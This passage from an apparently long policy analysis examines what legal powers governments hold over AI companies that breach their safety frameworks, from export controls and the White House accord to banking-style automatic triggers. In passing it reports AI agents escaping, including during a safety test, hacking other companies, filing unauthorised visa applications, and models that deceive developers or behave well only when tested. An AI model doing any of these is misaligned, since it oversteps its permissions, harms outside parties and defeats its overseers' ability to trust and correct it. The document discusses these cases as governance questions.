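| Export controls | The technology matters to national security and foreigners could obtain it | No, but poor protection of model weights would be strong evidence |
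| Defense Production Act | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | No, though it could justify a demand for information |
| Emergency economic powers | The president has declared an emergency over an extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Only if the breach involved a foreign threat |
| Procurement | A contract term or purchasing rule allows it | Yes, if the contract required the company to follow its framework |

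Export controls have already proved the quickest of these powers to use. The June letter invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Congress exempted most decisions under that act from the court review that federal agencies usually face, so a company that sued would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

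These controls don't directly forbid training, because a company that builds a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. But AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and an order like the June one could cut those researchers off from the model they are building. Commerce could slow development considerably this way.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials and facilities and make companies put government orders first. A president could try to use it to direct computing power away from a dangerous training run, but Congress meant the act to increase production, so this would be a new use and the company would have good grounds to sue. The act is better suited to collecting information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their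 safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but another president could issue a similar one.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It would suit a case in which foreign spies had stolen a model and were trying to sell it, but not one in which an American company had skipped its own safety tests at home. An emergency also does not give the president a general power to close a laboratory. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it.

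The government can also stop buying a company's products. This needs the least legal justification, because federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience. However, the company could keep developing models for other customers. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes audits and a safety condition for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that both depend on groundwork missing from the plan. Until reliable tests exist, a purchasing officer would have no good way to tell which companies qualify.

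Whether governments would use their powers therefore depends heavily on the kind of breach. Export officials would have an obvious reason to act if a company failed to protect the weights of a model that could attack power grids, because foreign hackers might steal them. But none of these powers would fit well if the company failed to monitor how its American staff used the model, even if the risk of a catastrophe was just as high.

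### Federal policy since September

The summer's escapes by AI agents pushed the White House to respond, and it began with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

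- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to stop. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so the companies choose their own auditors. Auditors report their findings to the company's board, so the government might never hear of a serious breach that an auditor discovers.

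Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. But the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

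On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. The task force will study whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past their safeguards. It will also study the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

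The task force's first action concerned Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour, and its leaders added that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

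They did not specify a punishment. The task force discussed no new laws or rules when it formally met on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Two days after the meeting, Clayton said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible for what their products did. But he said he did not want to hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

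By November the administration was offering incentives instead of threats. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, describes a White House meeting on the subject. To encourage AI companies to report serious cyber incidents, the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for 12 months. An administration statement described the protection more narrowly, as a way to help banks, energy suppliers and other critical businesses disclose attacks without fear, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, so it is uncertain how much protection an AI developer would get.

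Leniency may well lead companies to report more incidents, but it would also make a federal penalty less likely when a breach causes an incident. A company could report that its agents had broken into a bank and face no federal action over the safeguard it had left out. The recommendation does not bind state attorneys general, who could still sue.

The administration then set deadlines for the accord. On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced that each would have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord still has no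 penalty for breaking it.

| Date in 2026 | What prompted the government | What it did | Was the company legally bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | Anthropic refused some military uses | Designated it a supply-chain risk | The label affected its government business |
| 12 June | A possible jailbreak of Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users | Yes, for 18 days |
| Late June | The launch of GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit early access | No |
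| 29 September | Escapes by AI agents | Signed the accord | No |
| October | Visa applications by Anthropic's agents | Told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour | Unclear; no penalty specified |
| November | Slow reporting of incidents | Urged agencies to limit liability | No |

No official is known to have cited a breach of a safety framework as the reason for any of these actions. The two strongest actions were against Anthropic and came before the Hugging Face attack. Although that attack was the most damaging incident of the year, the White House responded with an agreement that the companies were free to refuse.

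### Why officials might act after a breach

Public alarm has already changed federal policy once. Trump created the task force after concern about catastrophic AI risks grew too strong for the administration to ignore, according to Shorouk News. If a breach led to deaths or a long power cut, officials would face far more pressure than they did over the Hugging Face incident, where nobody was hurt. They would react mainly to the harm, as California seems to have done. But the breach would help them justify a severe response, because punishing a company is easier to defend when it ignored its own rules.

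Both parties have also been willing to challenge AI companies. Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, and Democratic ones have sued it. A president who protected a company after a disaster could expect criticism from his own party. But state officials don't control export licences or federal contracts, and the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws rather than match them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

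The companies themselves have asked for rules, which makes it harder to dismiss intervention as hostile to business. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent process set out in law, though it said this while objecting to the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's own model. Its complaints about the process and the evidence were both reasonable, but a company accused of a breach will nearly always find fault with one or the other. A company's general support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when it is under investigation.

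Security officials may have more influence than any of these groups. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and he has warned that AI amplifies threats to water, electricity and communications. People in such posts can act on secret information and have powers that work faster than a consumer regulator's. They also tend to think about enemies, so they would probably treat a stolen model as an emergency, but they might see a company's failure to test whether its model deceives its own developers as an internal matter.

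### Why officials might hold back

Competition with China is the most common reason for leaving AI companies alone. Clayton told CNBC that the United States also faces capable rivals in Russia, Iran and North Korea and that "we need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. If American companies stopped work whenever one of them broke a promise, a less careful rival might catch up.

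This argument is stronger the longer the halt lasts. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival. An 18-day halt would use up about a tenth of that lead, while a six-month halt would use up all of it. Officials could therefore order a short halt to add a missing safeguard without giving up much of the lead. If the missing safeguard is protection against theft, a halt might even preserve the lead, because a rival that steals the model catches up immediately. Fear of foreign adversaries can also lead to restrictions, as it did with the Fable 5 order.

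The economy also depends heavily on a few AI companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and a long suspension could hurt its shareholders, its business customers and the government agencies that use its models. This did not prevent the controls imposed on Anthropic in June, but it may help explain why they lasted only 18 days. Anthropic also depended on the government. As Bove points out, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like the risk that the government might turn off its models. A company in that position has strong reasons to accept conditions quietly.

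Officials may also struggle to judge a breach, because they would need to understand the company's framework, its tests and its reasons for thinking that a safeguard was good enough. If they got it wrong, they could shut down a safe product and look foolish. But the government has technical staff who test models, and in June Anthropic promised it early access to new ones. Much of this access depends on companies' goodwill, because the administration's June order on testing models before release makes participation voluntary. Inexperience may also lead officials to overreact. If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, officials misjudged a small problem and imposed one of the harshest restrictions so far.

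The easiest course for a government is to let the company fix the problem. A company that has found its own mistake may know better than any official how to correct it, and can start the same day. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, federal officials could point to the pause as evidence that the system was working. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but needs government involvement.

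Relying on a pause is riskier, because outsiders often can't check what the company has stopped. Officials in Florida and California went to court despite OpenAI's pauses, but they were state rather than federal officials, and OpenAI's agents had by then attacked another company. If a company reported a breach that had hurt nobody, paused and promised to do better, the federal government would probably not intervene.

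### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission can restrict a model without showing that its developer broke a promise, but so far it has only asked questions. National regulators in Europe have acted faster when a familiar law applied. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. The same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Both cases concerned privacy, where the regulator had clear rules and years of practice. The Commission will probably be slower to act on catastrophic risk until it has similar experience.

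Britain knows a lot about advanced models but has little power over their developers. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. No British law specifically allows ministers to stop an AI company from releasing a model because it has broken its safety framework. Ministers could warn the public or share what they know with the American government, but they would depend on others to enforce anything. Britain also has more to lose from a quarrel with the leading developers, because most of them are American and could stop offering the institute early access.

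The Chinese government could intervene more easily than the others, but a company's breach of its own safety framework would matter least to its decision. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion, and regulators can order a service to stop without proving that the company deceived anyone or ignored its own policy. The rules concentrate on content and social stability. The government might well shut down a model it considered dangerous, but it would be enforcing its own standards rather than the company's. It also wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, so it has some of the same reasons as the US government to be patient with a developer whose mistake hasn't yet hurt anyone.

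## Proposals to tie company thresholds to government action

In every case so far, officials decided whether to act and how severely. A law could remove some of that choice by specifying in advance what a government must do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Researchers have proposed versions of this since 2023. They disagree mainly about who should set the threshold and how much freedom officials should keep once a model reaches it.

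### Company frameworks as a trial run for regulation

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks, describes a gradual route to regulation in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company can voluntarily promise certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability, and a regulator can later enforce much the same commitment.

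His main example is a model that could coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests setting the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at a better than 10% chance of success for a person who has the model's help, a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined person from getting this help, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

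This is more precise than most company thresholds, but nobody can test it directly, because doing so would require volunteers to build and release weapons. Developers must rely on substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe.

In September 2024, Karnofsky expected companies to spend a year or two finding out which tests and safeguards worked. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators could start to turn the proven practices into law perhaps two years after he wrote. That December, Karnofsky (2024) reported that industry leaders and governments were taking a significant interest in the idea. California moved faster than his timetable, enacting SB 53 in September 2025, before there were settled standards or a profession of auditors for the law to rely on.

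Paul Christiano also saw company frameworks as a step towards regulation, but he was more worried about the danger they would leave. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good frameworks might cut the risk tenfold and still leave a lot of it. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Such a state might require more protection before a developer trained a model larger than any existing one, or limit how fast the computing power behind the leading models could grow. He supported voluntary frameworks because he expected them to make such laws more likely, and said he would have had "significant reservations" had he expected the opposite.

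### Principles first, rules later

Legislators who want to act before the science is settled can write a law in general terms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

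They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They say the law should then probably become more specific. For example, it might first require developers to keep control of their models during tests. After reviewing many companies' methods, the regulator might add a requirement that staff be able to shut down any hacking test within five minutes.

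Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions. They assume, for instance, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They say more rules might be better from the start if those assumptions are wrong.

The close supervision is essential because a company could otherwise interpret a broad principle as loosely as it now interprets its own framework. California has little supervision of this kind, because SB 53 does not require any agency to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

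### Common thresholds

Other researchers want all companies to use the same thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes replacing the vague thresholds in existing frameworks with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested before it can plan to behave well only during tests.

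A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization would agree on the list, and frameworks and laws could then refer to it. Each framework would also commit its company to writing safety cases at set stages and adjusting its safeguards if a case was weak. A government would get earlier warning, because a model would pass some of the smaller tests before it became dangerous. But a new model might gain several of the skills at once, and international standards often take years to agree on.

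Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum, which companies could exceed but not go below. For hacking and biological weapons, they start from the harm that a model would add in a year:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 5% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million. If a model raises the success rate to 15%, the expected annual harm rises by $200 million, to $300 million.

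The researchers' central estimate is that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from hacking. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the exposure to below about 1.5% of what public access creates (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). The estimate is rough because it depends on a figure for worldwide cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, on the researchers' own guesses about how well access limits work, and on the assumption that AI gives defenders no help.

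Under their proposal, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network with a fixed amount of computation. This trigger doesn't depend on these dollar figures. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems without help.

No model had completed the simulated attack before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking, so Mythos Preview's higher score triggered nothing under it. A minimum standard common to all companies would have covered both models.

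Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but only about a 0.5% chance of failing fifty times in a row. Anterola and colleagues want testers to set the number of attempts in advance. They also define the trigger as a statistical lower bound so that one odd result won't activate it, but with their method, the bound rises above zero after a single success.

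The approach works better for some dangers than others. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical minimum for biological weapons. For AI that automates research, they propose measuring whether progress has sped up, which is close to what the leading companies already say they want to detect.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) adds a compulsory response. Regulators would define four levels of risk through examples of what a model can do. For instance, a model might reach the third level if it made a research team more than twice as fast. The developer could not release a model at that level without adequate safeguards. A developer that expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next tests would have to stop development until safeguards were ready.

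Ayobami compares this with American bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks wrote their own scenarios. After a 2010 reform, the Federal Reserve gave every bank the same scenarios, although banks could still use their own models to calculate their losses.

### Approval before training or release

Under a licensing system, a company cannot proceed until officials approve. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested such a system to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Ayobami lists pre-release licences as one way to enforce common rules.

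Licensing would solve one of the main problems with relying on breaches. Officials now have to discover that something has gone wrong and then prove it. Under licensing, the company would have to give them evidence of safety, and they could refuse the licence if that evidence was poor.

Requiring approval before training could prevent a dangerous model from being created, but officials could examine only the company's plans, security and record because there would be no model to test. Requiring approval before release would allow proper testing, but it would not cover the months in which a company uses a model privately. It would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI attributed most of that attack to a research model it had not released.

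Drug regulation is the usual comparison. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials. AI regulators would have to judge applications without comparable tests. They might miss a danger and approve the model, or delay a harmless model for months because they feared blame.

### How an automatic trigger works in banking

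American bank regulators have used automatic triggers for more than thirty years. In the 1980s, regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the hope that the banks would recover. Many lost more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress passed a law on "prompt corrective action", which set the triggers to force regulators to act sooner.

The law's triggers depend on a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out five capital categories, and regulators set most of the numerical cutoffs. The ratios below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

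| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
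| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The first three ratios compare increasingly strict definitions of capital with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with average total assets, without adjusting for risk. A bank that falls below the minimum on any of the four is undercapitalized.

Suppose a bank has $85 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8.5%. If it writes off $10 million of bad loans, its capital falls to $75 million and its risk-weighted assets to $990 million. The ratio is then about 7.6%, so the bank is undercapitalized.

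The bank has 15 days to tell the regulator about an event like this. Once it has notice that it is undercapitalized, it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to approve or reject the plan. Meanwhile, the bank may not pay dividends or let its total assets grow. It also generally may not buy other companies, open branches or start new lines of business. These limits apply automatically, even if the regulator would prefer to wait.

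If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized or fails to produce an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, shrink, give up a risky activity or dismiss its managers. If the bank becomes critically undercapitalized, the regulator must put it into receivership within 90 days, unless the regulator and the deposit insurer agree that another action would work better.

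Regulators therefore keep some discretion, mostly over which action to take. They can also act before capital falls. If a bank behaves unsafely, the OCC can treat it as if it were one capital category lower, but cannot use this power to move it into the lowest category.

The evidence on whether the system works is mixed. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed it in 2011, after the financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that never went through it. The process might still have saved other banks or prevented bigger losses, but those effects are difficult to measure.

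The main problem was that an automatic trigger can act only once the measure it depends on changes, and capital often falls only after a bank has been in difficulty for some time. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when it collapsed in March 2023, because its capital ratios did not reflect large losses on its bonds. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

### The same ladder for an AI model

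The simulated network attack could provide a similar measurement for hacking. In the illustration below, a government laboratory gives each model 100 attempts at the attack. The cut-offs are invented, and the deadlines come from banking.

| Stage | Attacks completed | Automatic limits on the developer | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | Repeat the test at set points in training | Check the results |
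| Watch | 1 to 19 | Report within 15 days; submit a safeguards plan within 45; no new users until the regulator accepts it | Decide on the plan within 60 days |
| Restricted | 20 to 49, or no acceptable plan | Vetted users only; no training of a stronger successor | Impose at least one further measure, such as outside monitors or tighter security |
| Halt | 50 or more | No use or further development, except for safety work | Within 90 days, confirm the halt or get a second agency's consent to something else |

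Unlike a bank that is short of capital, which lacks protection by definition, a model that is good at hacking may have strong safeguards. The developer should therefore be able to leave any stage by showing the regulator that its safeguards are strong enough for the model's abilities. Otherwise, the law would punish companies for building capable models even when they had made them safe.

Under the staged proposal, the government would intervene because of what the model could do. A developer could therefore reach the top stage without breaking any promises, and nobody would have to prove a breach first. A company would also move up a stage if it failed to submit a plan or carry it out.

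The April results suggest that legislators could not simply copy the banking rules. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten. Anthropic's best result would have gone from clear to requiring a halt in less than the 105 days that the banking rules allow for a plan (45 for the bank to write it and 60 for the regulator to review it). The automatic limits would have to apply from the day of the test result, and all other deadlines would have to be much shorter.

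The small number of attempts also makes the results uncertain. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, which covers three stages of the ladder. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had found only three successes in ten, enough for restriction but not for a halt. A hundred attempts would narrow the range, but a model close to a cut-off could still score on either side of it. Models also do better with more computation, so a company running its own test could lower the score by using less.

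Finally, the exception for safety work would need conditions of its own, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety test.

### The argument for binding companies to their thresholds

Each step in the argument for binding thresholds has some truth in it but also a serious weakness. Supporters can argue that AI companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so the thresholds they have written mark real danger. They can add that political disputes could not delay a response that the law had tied to those thresholds. On this view, legislators should make the thresholds binding and specify what the government will do when a model reaches one.

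Companies know their models best, but a company may have good reason to set a threshold somewhere other than where it knows the danger begins. Suppose reaching a legally binding threshold would cost a company $300 million in delays, and its next model has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold if the wording is strict and a 10% chance if it is loose. Loose wording then saves the company an expected (0.6 − 0.1) × $300 million = $150 million. If the threshold were voluntary and reaching it cost only $20 million, loose wording would save an expected $10 million. In this example, loose wording is worth 15 times as much to the company when the threshold is binding.

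Even without a law, Anthropic faced the pressure Karnofsky described to find that its models had not reached a threshold. GovAI reports that the company gave this pressure as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Writing a weak threshold is a different problem from hiding a breach, because a company with a weak threshold can openly keep all its promises.

A regulator could reduce the problem by setting a common minimum or by requiring companies to get their thresholds approved. Penalties should then apply only to the minimum, because few companies would voluntarily add a stricter threshold if the law punished them for failing to meet it. This approach draws on companies' extensive knowledge of the risks without letting them decide alone, which fits Schuett and colleagues' view that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at inventing them.

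It is less clear whether the published thresholds mark real danger. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons, read literally, would already cover "many models", and that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about. Anterola and colleagues cite this as evidence that Anthropic considers its wording a poor proxy for the risk. Companies can interpret such wording sensibly when they enforce it themselves, but a court or regulator might have to apply it literally.

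Karnofsky explains in his Carnegie Endowment essay that tests can be wrong in both directions. A model may look safe because the testers did not know how to bring out its full ability, or dangerous because it had memorized similar problems. He suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model comes near the tripwire rather than when it has clearly reached it. A buffer prevents some disasters but causes more false alarms. This tradeoff is easier to justify if the response to an early warning is mild, which is possible with a staged ladder but not with a single threshold that halts development.

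A fixed response would remove some political delay. In the Hugging Face case, nobody in the federal government had a deadline for deciding anything, and the White House eventually produced a voluntary agreement. Under an automatic rule, the White House would at least have had to explain its inaction.

Governments can err by acting quickly as well as by delaying. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days, and critics complained that there was no agreed threshold or formal test. An automatic rule could have protected Anthropic too, by specifying what evidence officials needed. But a rule that required a halt after a faulty test would cause harm that a sensible official could have avoided. Officials who didn't want a halt might also avoid ordering the test, and a government that strongly opposed one could ask legislators to suspend the law.

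The argument is therefore much stronger for common thresholds with public tests than for companies' own thresholds. Even then, it supports binding limits only for dangers that can be measured reasonably well, which may now include hacking but probably do not yet include biological weapons.

### Do frameworks delay regulation, or would binding them freeze it?

Some critics think that company frameworks make real regulation less likely. A reader who replied to Christiano's post argued that the frameworks help companies capture their regulators. In the reader's view, Anthropic invented its own method of managing risk while ignoring established ones, and if governments adopt it, the public will feel safer without being safer.

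Christiano answered that the realistic alternative to voluntary frameworks was usually less action, not more. Later events partly support him. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's policy was probably a substantial catalyst for the frameworks that followed, and lists SB 1047's required safety protocols among the later developments. SB 53 and the European Code of Practice also require frameworks. But the critics can point out that SB 53, the law California ended up with, lets companies choose their own standards. Nobody can know whether, without company frameworks, legislators would have passed a stricter law or no law at all.

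Another complaint is that the thresholds keep changing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, also on LessWrong, describes a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, which was to stop if AI deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have now done such things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause until they know what safeguards they need. A defender of frameworks could reply that researchers have learned since 2020 which behaviour is truly dangerous. That may be right, but a company could also use this argument to justify changing a threshold it finds inconvenient.

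*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty of if-then commitments, in which powerful countries would agree on measures to take once AI systems show certain abilities, and would verify one another's compliance. A critical reply compares this to racing to the edge of a cliff and hoping to be able to stop. The objection applies to every national or international trigger, and is strongest when AI abilities can jump between one test and the next.

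The opposite criticism is that governments might bind companies too soon. In 2024, Karnofsky himself thought it was probably too early to require companies to follow particular if-then commitments, because many of the tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agree in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They want governments to be able to change the numbers in a threshold and, if necessary, replace the measurement.

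Karnofsky has since moved further from firm commitments. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says one original aim was to push companies to prepare safeguards urgently. That could work without ironclad promises, as long as companies would be embarrassed to fall short. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. But Anthropic loosened its promises mainly because rivals might not keep similar ones. A law that bound every large developer would weaken that reason, at least among companies within its reach.

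Banking law suggests a way to reduce the risk of locking current science into a statute. Congress wrote the categories and many of the consequences into law but left most of the ratios to the regulators, who may add new measures or drop old ones. In 2013, the regulators added the common equity ratio after the financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the older measures. An AI law could similarly set the duty to act and let a technical agency update the tests. Companies would then lobby the agency instead of Congress, so the agency would need to publish its reasons for every change.

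### What legislators have enacted

Legislators have adopted parts of most of these designs, but no automatic trigger.

| Proposal | What is in force or enacted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turn company frameworks into law | California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their own | Any duty on officials to respond to a breach |
| Start with principles and add detail | The EU AI Act sets broad duties, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them | Specific rules based on experience of enforcement |
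| Common thresholds | Shared limits on computing power decide which developers the laws cover | A shared level of dangerous ability that requires safeguards |
| Approval before training or release | China requires a security assessment for some public AI services | Approval in American or EU law based on a general-purpose model's catastrophic risk |
| Automatic triggers | None for dangerous abilities | A test result that obliges a government to act |

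California and New York share a definition of catastrophic risk, which specifies the size of a disaster rather than the AI capability that might cause one. Two developers can therefore use the same definition and still set very different thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues think that a common minimum could become enforceable through the European Code or a successor to SB 53. Europe is closer to this, because the Commission already has strong powers over models on the European market. It would still need to decide which test results should lead it to use those powers, and making that trigger binding would require a change in the law. California would need a new statute and an agency with the staff to run the tests.
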